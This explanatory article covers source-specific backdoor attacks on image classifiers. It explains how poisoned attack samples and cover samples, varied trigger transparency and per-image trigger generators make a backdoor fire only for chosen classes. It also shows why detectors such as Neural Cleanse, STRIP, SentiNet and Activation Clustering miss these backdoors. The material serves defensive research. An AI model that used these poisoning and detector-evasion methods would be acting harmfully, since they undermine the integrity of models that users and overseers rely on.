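# Source-specific backdoor attacks and why global nearest-neighbour ranking can miss them

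## Backdoored classifiers and how detectors are scored

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but gives an answer the attacker chose when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face recognition system with an unusually narrow backdoor. When a crooked system administrator wears the trigger, such as a pair of oddly shaped sunglasses, the system identifies the administrator as the company's chief executive. If anyone else wears the same sunglasses, the system still identifies them correctly.

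In this example, the administrator is the source class, the true class whose triggered inputs the attacker wants misclassified, and the chief executive is the target class. A source-specific backdoor works only on chosen source classes, while a source-agnostic one would make the classifier identify anyone wearing the sunglasses as the chief executive. A source-agnostic backdoor is easier to expose, because a security team that suspects the sunglasses can paste them onto a few staff photographs and see the predictions change. The same test misses a source-specific backdoor unless one of the photographs shows the administrator.

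### Layers and activations

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one of a fixed list of classes. A deep neural network does this with a chain of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. With N layers, the whole network is

f(x) = f_N( … f_2( f_1(x) ) … ).

The activation of an input x at layer l, written h_l(x), is the vector that the layer produces for x. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a basic layer, which multiplies the previous activation by a table of weights, adds numbers called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. The final layer gives each class a score, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

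So a photograph becomes a series of points, one per layer, each in a space with as many dimensions as that layer has outputs. Two photographs can be close together at one layer and far apart at another. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into more complex shapes. As a result, pictures that merely look alike are often neighbours in the early layers, while pictures of the same class become neighbours towards the last layers.

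Training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights and biases to reduce a loss function, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels in the training data. The training algorithm does not check whether those labels are correct.

### How poisoned data plant a backdoor

In the first demonstration, Gu and colleagues took some of the training images, stamped the trigger on them, changed their labels to the target class, and mixed them with the rest. A network trained on this mixture can fit the clean images in the ordinary way, and the easiest way to fit the altered ones is to treat the trigger as evidence for the target class. Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, call this dirty-label poisoning and describe it as the most common way to plant a backdoor.

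In one experiment, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three broad classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They trained three networks, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of the triggered stop signs, respectively, as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. The bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful buyer might have noticed, but the drop is hard to see in the overall average. The team also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

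In the last convolutional layer of one traffic-sign network (convolutional layers scan an image for local patterns), three groups of neurons were active only when the trigger was present, so the network had in effect learned a small trigger detector in addition to its normal sign classifier.

An attacker may not need many poisoned images. Tang and colleagues cite an earlier attack that reached an 86.3% success rate with as few as 115. To make the backdoor source-specific, the attacker adds cover samples, which are images from other classes that carry the trigger and keep their true labels.

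### What attackers and defenders control

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers by how much they control. Poison-only attackers can alter part of the training data but nothing else. Training-controlled attackers can also change how training runs, and model-controlled attackers edit the network's parameters or architecture directly.

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang and colleagues assume a poison-only attacker, who controls some of the data sources but never touches the model or the training run. They do let this attacker know the network's architecture and training settings. The SSDT ("source-specific and dynamic-triggers") attack that Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* requires control of the training run, because the attacker trains the classifier jointly with a second network that draws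 a different trigger for every image. A company that trains its own model on pictures gathered from the web has to worry about poison-only attackers, while one that downloads a finished model from a stranger also has to worry about attackers who control the training.

These categories overlap somewhat. Gu and colleagues allow their attacker to change the learning rate or even set the weights by hand, yet Le and colleagues class BadNets as poison-only, presumably because the attack needs only altered data. Le and colleagues also state a poison-only threat model for their own detector, then test it on nine attacks, four of which they class as training-controlled. If anything, this makes the test harder than their stated assumption requires.

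Defenders also differ, mostly in what they inspect. Some methods search the training data for poisoned examples, which doesn't help someone who received only the finished model. Others examine the model as a whole to decide whether it contains a backdoor, and sometimes which class is the target. That is useful before a purchase, but as Mo and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper, a defender who knows the target class still can't tell which of the inputs assigned to it are malicious. Input-level detectors examine each input as it arrives at test time and flag the suspicious ones, so they can protect a model that is already in use.

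The detectors that rank nearest neighbours are input-level detectors. The original one is TED (Topological Evolution Dynamics), which compares an input's activations with those of clean inputs, layer by layer. A defender who wants to use it needs two things:

- Access to the output of the network's intermediate layers. A web service that returns only a label is not enough.
- A validation set of clean, labelled inputs, with m of them per class.

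The required size of m matters a great deal. Mo and colleagues used 200 inputs per class when they tested TED on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. Le and colleagues require at least two per class and use two to 20 in their experiments. The defender does not need the training data, an example of the trigger, or knowledge of whether the model has a backdoor.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

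The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs from the source classes that the model assigns to the target class. If the attacker submits 200 triggered photographs of the administrator and the system identifies 194 of them as the chief executive, the rate is 97%. The attacker also wants accuracy on clean inputs to stay high, and it often does. Le and colleagues mounted TaCT, the source-specific attack from *Demon in the Variant*, on a standard image network. It succeeded 99.75% of the time, and clean accuracy was 94.15%, slightly above the 93.91% of the same network with no attack. Source-specific attacks are also measured by leakage, the misclassification of triggered inputs from classes outside the chosen sources.

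An input-level detector gives each input a suspicion score and flags those that score above a threshold. The positives are poisoned inputs, meaning test inputs that carry the trigger and activate the backdoor. An image of a colleague who wears the administrator's sunglasses but is correctly identified is therefore a negative, and flagging it is a false alarm. When Mo and colleagues tested against SSDT, half of their benign images carried the trigger without activating the backdoor.

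Suppose a detector receives 1,000 inputs, 50 of which are poisoned, and flags 40 of the poisoned inputs and 19 of the 950 clean ones.

- True positive rate, or recall: the share of poisoned inputs caught, 40/50 = 80%.
- False positive rate: the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged, 19/950 = 2%.
- Precision: the share of flagged inputs that really are poisoned, 40/59 = 68%.
- F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.68 × 0.80 / (0.68 + 0.80) = 0.73.

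The true and false positive rates do not depend on how common poisoned inputs are. Precision does. If π is the fraction of inputs that are poisoned, then by the formula in Sameni (2025), *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

Here is the same imaginary detector, with its 80% and 2%, facing 100,000 inputs:

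| Poisoned inputs | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 98% | 0.88 |
| 1 in 20 | 4,000 | 1,900 | 68% | 0.73 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 1,998 | 4% | 0.07 |

Research tests usually have a share of poisoned inputs near the top of that table. Mo and colleagues, for instance, evaluated detectors against SSDT on 4,000 images, half of them poisoned. A detector's precision would be much lower than in such a test if it were used at an office door where an impostor appears once a month.

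The remaining measure, AUROC, does not depend on a choice of threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the detector catch more poisoned inputs but also raise more false alarms. Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at each threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and AUROC is the area under it. Sameni shows that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned input gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one.

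If three poisoned inputs score 9, 7 and 4, and four clean ones score 8, 3, 2 and 1, there are twelve pairs of one poisoned and one clean input. The poisoned input scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets about 0.5.

Now suppose the poisoned inputs score 5, 2 and 1, and the clean ones 8, 6, 4 and 3. The poisoned input scores higher in only two of the twelve pairs, so the AUROC is 0.17. This is worse than the 0.5 expected from random scoring, because the detector tends to score poisoned inputs as *more* normal than clean ones.

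Scores like this occur in real tests. Le and colleagues report that SCALE-UP, a detector that amplifies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction holds steady, had an AUROC of 0.2145 against one attack on traffic signs. On the same dataset, with two clean inputs per class, TED scored 0.1400 against Blend, an attack that mixes its trigger into the image as an overlay. Reversing TED's verdicts would raise that score to 0.86, but it would also lower TED's score against BadNets in the same set-up from 0.9230 to 0.077. The defender doesn't know which attack is in play, and so can't tell when to reverse the verdicts.

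A detector can also have a respectable AUROC and still be useless in practice. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, but a deployed detector needs a single threshold, chosen without any poisoned examples to tune it on. Against TaCT on small photographs, with five clean inputs per class, TED had an AUROC of 0.6860 and an F1 of 0.0385. A detector that catches one poisoned input out of fifty and raises one false alarm would have the same F1. TED's scores partly separated poisoned inputs from clean ones, but its threshold was badly placed. Le and colleagues count any AUROC below 0.7 as a failure, so TED also fails by that standard. AUROC also doesn't reflect the problem in the table above, because it is calculated from the false positive rate. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that AUROC can be deceptive when positives are rare, since many false alarms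 may still amount to a low false positive rate.

### Datasets and an ambiguous abbreviation

Most measurements of ranking detectors use three image collections. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of everyday objects and animals. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has photographs of 43 kinds of road sign. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and is much harder. The network that Le and colleagues trained on it reached a clean accuracy of only about 61%, so it mislabels many inputs even without an attack.

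The abbreviation "SSBA" is ambiguous in the literature. Some papers use it for source-specific backdoor attacks, and others for sample-specific ones, in which the trigger varies from input to input. *BAAT* uses it in the sample-specific sense, as does the software library BackdoorBench for its attack *attack.SSBA*. The two properties are independent. TaCT is source-specific but stamps the same trigger on every image, while a sample-specific attack may work on every class. SSDT is both source-specific and sample-specific.

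## How a trigger is made to work only on chosen source classes

A network with the sunglasses backdoor must recognise everyone correctly without the sunglasses, misidentify the administrator as the chief executive when the administrator wears them, and still recognise anyone else who wears them. Ordinary data poisoning often makes the network misidentify colleagues in the sunglasses as the chief executive too, which cover samples are meant to prevent.

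### The definition and the two training sets

Mo and colleagues write the three requirements as equations. Let f(x) stand for the class that the network predicts for an input x, y for the true class of x, t for the target class, S for the set of source classes, and A(x) for x with the trigger added. The network has a source-specific backdoor if

- f(x) = y for clean inputs,
- f(A(x)) = t when y is in S,
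- f(A(x)) = y when y is not in S.

No real network satisfies these equations on every input. Leakage is the share of triggered inputs from classes outside S that the network classifies as t.

For a trigger that the attacker stamps onto a picture, Tang and colleagues define

A(x) = (1 − κ) · x + κ · δ,

where δ is the pattern and κ is a mask with one value per pixel. Where κ is 1, the pattern replaces the picture. Where κ is 0, the picture stays as it was, and values in between give a see-through trigger.

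The attacker then mixes two sets of altered images into the clean training data:

- Attack samples, (A(x), t) for images x from a source class. These are photographs of the administrator in sunglasses, labelled as the chief executive.
- Cover samples, (A(x), y) for images x from other classes. These are photographs of other employees in the same sunglasses, labelled with their own names.

TaCT, short for targeted contamination attack, consists of nothing more than this.

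Papers differ on whether the cover samples should include triggered images of the target class. Mo and colleagues' definition includes them, while some later attacks leave them out. The choice probably makes little difference, because a correctly labelled photograph of the chief executive in sunglasses does nothing to stop a network from learning to classify everyone in sunglasses as the chief executive.

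### Why attack samples alone are not enough

It isn't obvious that an attacker needs cover samples. If every attack sample shows the administrator, the network is never trained on a wrongly labelled picture of anyone else, so it is unclear why the network would misclassify other people.

Tang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB traffic signs. They stamped a box-shaped trigger on 200 images (about 0.5% of the training data), all from one class, labelled them as the target class, and trained a network without cover samples. When they then stamped the trigger on images from every class, the network classified 54.6% of them as the target class. The source and target are two of 43 classes, so nearly all of these errors came from classes the attacker had not poisoned.

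They repeated the experiment with more images and more source classes, averaging over five runs each time:

| Attack samples | Source classes | Triggered images from all classes sent to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 54.6% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 67.1% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 83.1% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 95.8% |

Using ten times as many images from the same class raised the rate by only 12.5 percentage points. Spreading the 2,000 images over ten classes made the backdoor work on almost everything.

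Using attack samples from a single source does not ensure that the trigger works only on that source. As a simplified example, suppose a face recognition network adds up the evidence that a photograph shows the chief executive, and gives that answer when the total passes 10. The sunglasses contribute a points and the administrator's face contributes b. Clean photographs of the administrator carry the right label, so training keeps b below 10. The attack samples push a + b above 10, but nothing in the data limits a by itself. A network with a = 12 and b = 1 fits the training data as well as one with a = 7 and b = 6, but with a = 12 the sunglasses work on anybody. Adding cover samples keeps a below 10, because a network with a above 10 misclassifies them.

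Real networks don't add up evidence this neatly, but another measurement by Tang and colleagues suggests that they do something similar. They put the trigger on random images that belonged to no class, and the trigger alone was enough for the networks to assign at least 98.7% of them to the target. The rate on real signs from other classes was lower, presumably because a sign's features also count as evidence for its own class.

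A few cover samples change the result a great deal. In the next experiment, the attack samples made up 2% of the data, about 800 images, all from one class. Based on the table above, the model would probably have assigned roughly 60% of triggered images to the target class without cover samples.

| Cover samples (share of training data) | Misclassified outside the source class | Success on the source class |
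|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12.1% | 97.0% |
| 0.2% | 8.5% | 96.9% |
| 0.5% | 5.7% | 96.3% |
| 0.6% | 4.8% | 97.0% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 98.0% |

The top row corresponds to about 40 cover images. Using them slightly lowers the attack's success, since networks trained without cover samples classified about 99% of triggered source images as the target class. Going from 0.6% to 1% brought almost no further improvement. The backdoor may not cause all the remaining errors. These networks also misclassified about 3.5% of clean signs, so if the error rate counts every wrong answer and not just the target class, much of the 4.7% is ordinary error.

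### Which classes leak

Some papers call leakage "collateral damage", and others call it the attack's "false positive rate", which is unrelated to a detector's false positive rate.

An attacker has good reason to limit how often the trigger works outside the chosen source classes. For example, if the trigger is a pair of sunglasses and a face-recognition door lock mistakes a colleague in a similar pair for the chief executive, somebody will probably investigate the lock.

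In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) noticed leakage while building test cases for a detector. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with 1,000 triggered pictures of automobiles labelled as trucks, and used no cover samples. One trigger changed four pixels. The other was a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, which changed each affected pixel by about half a percent of its range. They trained 25 networks with each trigger, and the average success rate was 97.8% for the four-pixel trigger and 97.4% for the chessboard.

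The trigger was then added to pictures from each of the eight classes that were neither source nor target. With 25 networks, this gave 200 leakage rates per trigger. Many of the networks classified a large share of the triggered pictures from at least one of these classes as "truck", even though every attack sample had been an automobile.

Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the backdoor being too imprecise to separate the source class from classes that look like it. The rough sum above gives the same prediction. With a = 7 and b = 6, the administrator in sunglasses scores 13. A colleague whose face is similar enough to contribute 4 points scores 11 and is also classified as the chief executive.

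The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Their histograms pool all eight classes, so they show that leakage was high for some classes but not that those classes were the ones most like automobiles. Xiang and colleagues also used the trained networks to search for the smallest change that would make most pictures of a given class be classified as trucks. For the classes with high leakage, this change was about as small as it was for automobiles. The network therefore treated those classes much like the source class, but this result doesn't show why.

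### The mixed-label attack and the amount of cover

The most systematic measurements of leakage come from *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, December 2025). The paper mainly presents a detector called CSO, which Yang and colleagues wanted to test on a difficult attack. They call their attack mixed-label because it combines mislabelled attack samples with correctly labelled triggered images.

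They present the method as novel, but it is essentially the same as TaCT's. They draw cover samples from every class that is neither a source nor a target, and allow several sources and several targets. They also look for the smallest number of attack samples that still gives a success rate of about 90%, which makes the backdoor harder to find. Most of their experiments use equal numbers of attack and cover samples.

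The table gives some of their results, averaged over ten networks each. The TinyImageNet networks used only 40 of its 200 classes.

| Dataset and sources | Trigger | Attack samples | Leakage without / with cover samples | Success without / with cover samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one source | Small patch | 0.1% | 54.27% / 24.55% | 92.16% / 92.11% |
| CIFAR-10, one source | Single pixel | 3.0% | 36.38% / 4.26% | 93.01% / 92.01% |
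| GTSRB, seven sources | Small patch | 3.2% | 98.84% / 6.54% | 100.00% / 99.14% |
| GTSRB, seven sources | Blended patch | 3.2% | 10.88% / 1.59% | 93.77% / 95.77% |
| TinyImageNet, seven sources | Small patch | 1.8% | 90.43% / 34.14% | 98.61% / 85.21% |

Cover samples reduced leakage in all twelve pairings of dataset and trigger that Yang and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, attack success barely fell. On TinyImageNet, it fell by 4 to 13 percentage points, and leakage stayed between 20% and 34% for all four triggers. One likely reason is that the TinyImageNet networks classified only 65% of clean images correctly, and a network that often confuses classes can't reliably apply a rule that depends on the class.

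Leakage without cover samples also depends heavily on the trigger. On GTSRB, the solid patch leaked almost completely, while a blended, partly transparent patch leaked only 10.88%. On CIFAR-10, two attacks that alter the whole image also leaked little. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, leaked 3.64%, and Bpp, which reduces its range of colours, leaked 2.52%. So the 54.6% that Tang and colleagues found applies to one trigger on one dataset, and an attacker who picks a different trigger may need few cover samples or none.

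Yang and colleagues also varied the number of cover samples for the small patch on CIFAR-10, keeping the attack samples at 50 images (0.1% of the data). Leakage was 54.27% with no cover samples, 29.34% with 25, 12.46% with 100 and 11.77% with 150. As on GTSRB, most of the reduction came from the first few cover images. Attack success fell from 92.16% to 88.85% over the same range.

An attacker can't rely on a fixed ratio of cover images to attack images. Tang and colleagues reduced leakage to about 12% with one cover image for every twenty attack images, while Yang and colleagues needed two cover images for every attack image to reach the same level. The datasets, triggers and networks all differed, so it's hard to say which of them caused the gap.

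### Triggers made from ordinary features

The patches and chessboards above are not a natural part of the pictures. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) instead built triggers out of things the network already recognises. In their main example, a face recognition system names a third person whenever two particular people appear in the same photograph. In another, an object detector reports a traffic light when the image shows a person holding an umbrella overhead.

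The training data come from a program called a mixer, which joins two pictures. For small pictures, it puts half of one next to half of the other. For larger photographs, it cuts a face out of one and pastes it into an unimportant part of the other. If A and B are the two people and C is the target, every mixture of an A picture with a B picture gets the label C.

The mixer leaves a visible seam, which caused the same kind of problem as a trigger without cover samples. When Lin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with these mixtures alone, the attack worked, but often because the network had learned to associate a straight seam with class C, regardless of whether the image contained A and B. To solve this, they added mixed samples, which join two pictures of the *same* class and keep that class's label. Seams then appear under every label and no longer predict any of them, so the network has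 to use the content on either side.

With mixed samples included, the attack succeeded on 80.8% of composite inputs for everyday objects, 85.6% for traffic signs, 86.3% for faces and 89.2% for news articles, where the trigger was a change of topic halfway through. The attack on the face recognition system needed only 467 mislabelled images in a training set of about 600,000.

The composite attack isn't strictly source-specific, however, because the pair of faces can also act as an ordinary trigger in photographs of other people. When Lin and colleagues pasted both faces into the background of such photographs, the system classified them as the target in 81.7% of cases.

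### Different triggers for attack and cover samples

TaCT stamps the same trigger on both kinds of sample. In *CASSOCK*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that this makes it hard for source-specific attacks to combine high success with low leakage. They propose two changes, which can be used separately or together.

The simpler change is to vary the trigger's transparency. The attacker puts a faint trigger on the attack samples and a solid one on the cover samples. At test time, the attacker uses the solid trigger, even though the network has learned to ignore it on other classes.

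In the rough sum from earlier, suppose the faint trigger is worth half as much as the solid one. Then a/2 + b must be above 10 for the attack samples, while a must still be below 10 for the cover samples. This means b must be above 5, so the network must rely heavily on the administrator's face. With equal triggers, b could have been close to zero. When the administrator arrives in the solid sunglasses, a + b is well above 10.

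The attacker also changes the trigger's content, making it out of features of the target class so that it doesn't stand out from normal data. Wang and colleagues take ten images that a network confidently assigns to the target class. They search for a mask that keeps as little of these images as possible while still letting the network recognise the class when noise replaces everything else. What the mask keeps becomes the trigger, and the attacker adds it to the poisoned pictures with the mixers from the composite attack.

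If the target is "horse", a cover sample might be a picture of a dog with pieces of a horse in it, labelled "dog", and training on many such pictures makes the network worse at recognising both animals. Wang and colleagues therefore add a term to the loss function that gives extra weight to clean source images, clean target images and attack samples. Without it, accuracy on clean images and the attack's success rate fall, and leakage rises. An attacker who can only supply data can't change the loss function, so this version of the attack, unlike the transparency version, requires control of the training run.

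They compared the attacks with a baseline that puts the same small square on both kinds of sample, and averaged the results over six source-target pairs. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Attack | MNIST success / leakage | CIFAR-10 success / leakage | GTSRB success / leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trigger on both | 97.18% / 5.6% | 92.84% / 13.7% | 93.44% / 15.1% |
| Different transparency | 99.12% / 0.7% | 95.28% / 1.5% | 95.92% / 2.3% |
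| Target-class content | 96.41% / 3.8% | 93.46% / 2.7% | 94.58% / 3.5% |
| Both changes | 97.26% / 2.1% | 96.33% / 1.7% | 96.21% / 1.9% |

Changing the trigger's transparency had a larger effect on leakage than changing its content, cutting it from 13.7% to 1.5% on CIFAR-10 while attack success rose. The content version was designed mostly to evade detectors. However, the TaCT baseline looks weak. It leaked 15.1% on GTSRB, where Tang and colleagues got 4.7% from a similar recipe with a different network and different amounts of poison. CASSOCK's advantage would probably be smaller against a better-tuned TaCT.

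### A new trigger for every image

In SSDT, the attacker trains the classifier f alongside a generator g, which looks at an image x and produces a pattern g(x) to add to it. At each step, the training program picks one of four tasks at random, with probabilities that the attacker sets, and adjusts both networks to do better at it:

- **Clean task.** Take any image x and train f to give its true class.
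- **Backdoor task.** Take an image x from the source class, add its own trigger g(x), and train f to give the target class.
- **Cover task.** Take an image x from another class, add its own trigger g(x), and train f to give the true class. Mo and colleagues call this the laundry task.
- **Cross-trigger task.** Take two images x and x′, add the trigger g(x′) to x, and train f to give the true class of x.

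The clean, backdoor and cover tasks correspond to the three equations in the definition. The cross-trigger task adds a fourth condition, that a trigger made for one image must not work on another. Mo and colleagues adapt this task from an earlier attack with input-dependent triggers. Someone who intercepts a poisoned photograph of the administrator can't reuse its trigger on another photograph, even one of the same person.

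Because the generator sees the whole image, it could in principle draw a special mark on source-class images and something harmless on the rest. The classifier would then only have to detect the mark, making it an ordinary trigger that works on any class once someone copies it across. Training on swapped triggers also prevents this, because the classifier has to ignore the mark on any image it wasn't drawn for.

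Mo and colleagues report how often the finished networks gave the intended answer in each case, and how often a network with no backdoor was right about clean images:

| Images | Intended answer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | True class | 98.98% | 93.68% | 98.86% |
| Source class, own trigger | Target class | 99.47% | 98.40% | 99.31% |
| Other classes, own trigger | True class | 97.18% | 93.39% | 97.57% |
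| Any class, another image's trigger | True class | 97.03% | 89.63% | 94.98% |
| Clean, on a network without a backdoor | True class | 99.37% | 94.50% | 99.10% |

A triggered image that gets its true class hasn't leaked, so the row for other classes shows that leakage was at most 2.8% on MNIST, 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on GTSRB. Most of the 6.6% is probably ordinary error, since the same network misclassified 6.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The attack is weakest when an image carries a trigger made for a different image. About one in ten CIFAR-10 images got the wrong class in that test.

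Because the generator changes throughout training, the attacker can't prepare the poisoned images in advance and add them to somebody else's dataset. At test time, the attacker also has to run the generator on each picture and alter it digitally, so a physical object such as a pair of sunglasses can't serve as the trigger.

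## Why detectors that expect a dominant trigger miss these attacks

The first backdoor detectors were built on the assumption that the trigger determines the network's output regardless of the rest of the image. Tang and colleagues call this trigger dominance, and it holds for ordinary attacks such as BadNets. A dominant trigger still works after a defender pastes it onto another photograph, or blends the photograph containing it with a second one. Photographs with the sunglasses will also produce activations more similar to each other than to those from real photographs of the chief executive, so they form a separate cluster.

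Cover samples remove this dominance, because the backdoor then also needs the administrator's face. They also make the separate cluster hard to see. Tang and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of activations from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores, for images that a GTSRB network assigned to the target class. The poisoned and clean images formed separate groups when the attack used no cover samples, but mixed together when it did. However, a two-dimensional plot can hide a gap that exists in the other few hundred dimensions.

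Tang and colleagues tested four existing detectors. On GTSRB, their TaCT attack used 800 attack samples from one source class and 400 cover samples from two other classes. Neural Cleanse and Activation Clustering try to identify a backdoor's target class, so the team trained 1,376 networks to test them, using 32 triggers for each of the 43 possible target classes. SentiNet and STRIP check individual inputs, and the team tested them on 4,000 images, half of which contained triggers.

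The table gives each detector's false positive rate when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the attacks. A detector that flagged at random would have a rate of 95%.

| Detector | GTSRB: source-agnostic / TaCT | CIFAR-10: source-agnostic / TaCT |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% / 95.3% | 5.36% / 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% / 77.5% | 0% / 21.1% |
| SentiNet | 0.08% / 82.6% | 0% / 85.9% |
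| STRIP | 1.82% / 75.4% | 0% / 21.6% |

### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images of every other class to that one. It measures size by the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the changes. The pattern has to be large for most classes, but for the target class of an ordinary backdoor, the search finds something like the trigger, which is small.

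To decide whether the smallest pattern is suspiciously small, Neural Cleanse computes an anomaly index:

AI = |smallest size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD).

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. An index above 2 counts as a backdoor.

Suppose the patterns for five classes have sizes 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100, the MAD is 10, and the index for the smallest pattern is 80/14.8 = 5.4, so Neural Cleanse flags the network. Now suppose the attacker had used cover samples. The small trigger no longer works on images from every class, so the search finds a larger pattern, say of size 85. The index drops to 15/14.8 = 1.0, and Neural Cleanse doesn't flag the network.

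With the threshold at 2, Neural Cleanse flagged 89 of the 1,376 target classes in the TaCT test, a recall of 6.5%. It also flagged 3,096 clean classes, which gives a precision of 2.8%. The precision is low partly because each network has 42 clean classes and only one target, so random flagging would achieve about 2.3%. But Neural Cleanse flagged 5.4% of the clean classes, nearly the same rate as for target classes, so its flags were almost useless for telling the two apart.

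Another experiment supports the explanation that Neural Cleanse works by detecting dominance. Tang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on five networks whose triggers worked on different shares of all images. As the share increased, the search found smaller patterns, and at about 50% the target class began to stand out from the others. Leakage therefore makes a backdoor easier to find with Neural Cleanse, which gives the attacker another reason to use cover samples.

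A defender could instead search for a separate pattern for every pair of source and target class. With 43 classes, that means 1,806 searches rather than 43, and with thousands of faces it means millions. Neural Cleanse discusses a shortcut that needs far fewer rounds, but Tang and colleagues argue that it can't work when a single round has a recall of 6.5%.

Neural Cleanse also has weaknesses unrelated to source classes. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested it on source-agnostic backdoors with small, fixed triggers, which should be its easiest case. Across four large networks on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, it correctly judged both the clean and the backdoored version only for a 19-layer network on CIFAR-10. They also proved that it can never find a backdoor in a classifier with two classes, because the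 two trigger sizes are always equally far from their median and the anomaly index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or 0.67.

Network depth doesn't explain the failure on TaCT, though. Tang and colleagues' GTSRB network had only six convolutional and two dense layers, and Neural Cleanse did well on it when the backdoor was source-agnostic.

### STRIP and SentiNet

STRIP blends a suspicious image with a number of randomly chosen clean images and looks at how certain the network is about each blend. It measures this by the entropy of the class probabilities,

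H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

which is 0 when the network is certain of one class and 2 when it is evenly split among four. Blending two ordinary photographs usually confuses the network, so the entropy is high. If one photograph contains a dominant trigger, the network keeps predicting the target class with confidence. STRIP therefore flags images whose blends have *low* entropy.

When STRIP blends the administrator's photograph with a colleague's, the sunglasses may survive, but the administrator's face becomes a mixture of two faces. The backdoor needs both the sunglasses and the administrator's face, so it may not activate. Blending with another photograph of the administrator would disrupt the backdoor less, but with 43 classes, a random choice picks the source class only about once in 43 tries. On CIFAR-10, the odds are one in ten, which may be why STRIP's false positive rate there was much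 lower.

Tang and colleagues tested this by giving STRIP the source class and blending inputs only with images from that class. At a 95% true positive rate, its false positive rate fell from 75.4% to 54.2% on GTSRB and from 21.6% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10. Even with information that no real defender would have, STRIP flagged more than half of the clean traffic signs. Blending two images of the same class still damages the details in both.

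SentiNet finds the region of an image that most influenced the network's decision, pastes it onto clean images, and counts how many the network then misclassifies. Covering part of an image can itself cause errors, so SentiNet also pastes a patch of noise in the same place and records how confident the network remains. A region is probably a trigger if it causes many misclassifications while noise in the same place leaves the network confident.

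With TaCT, pasting the sunglasses onto photographs of colleagues rarely fools the network, and the result looks much like that of pasting a harmless region. Tang and colleagues gave SentiNet the exact position of the trigger, so difficulty finding the trigger does not explain the false positive rate of 82.6%.

### Activation Clustering and SCAn

Activation Clustering collects the network's last hidden layer activations for all the images in one class, reduces each image's activations to ten numbers, and splits them into two groups with 2-means clustering. It then computes a silhouette score, which measures how much closer the points are to their own group than to the other. The two groups should overlap in a clean class, while an ordinary backdoor makes them distinct in its target class. In the TaCT test, the silhouette scores of target classes did not stand out from those of clean classes.

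Tang and colleagues designed their own detector, SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), to find the two groups anyway. It uses something that Activation Clustering ignores, namely how images vary in the other classes. SCAn treats the activation r of an image in class t as a sum,

r = μ_t + ε,

where μ_t is the identity of the class and ε is the variation within it. For a face, μ_t reflects whose face it is, and ε reflects pose, lighting and expression. SCAn assumes that ε follows the same distribution in every class, since anybody can smile or turn their head. It then proceeds as follows:

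1. From a small clean dataset, estimate how identities differ between classes and how images vary within a class.
2. Describe each class in two ways: as a single group around μ_t, and as two groups around separate centres μ_1 and μ_2, with the same variation in both.
3. Compute how much better the second description fits, J_t = Σ [d(r, μ_t)² − d(r, μ_j)²], where the sum runs over the images in the class and μ_j is the centre of the group that SCAn put the image in.
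4. Flag the class if J_t, after standardisation, is far above the values for the other classes.

The distance d, the Mahalanobis distance, helps SCAn where 2-means fails because it measures each direction in units of the normal variation in that direction. Suppose activations typically vary by 10 units with lighting but by only 1 unit in some other direction, and the poisoned images sit 4 units away in that other direction. Then 2-means will probably split the class into bright and dark photographs, because the spread is largest along the lighting direction. For SCAn, the poisoned images are four times the normal variation away, whereas a 4-unit difference in lighting is only 0.4 times the normal variation.

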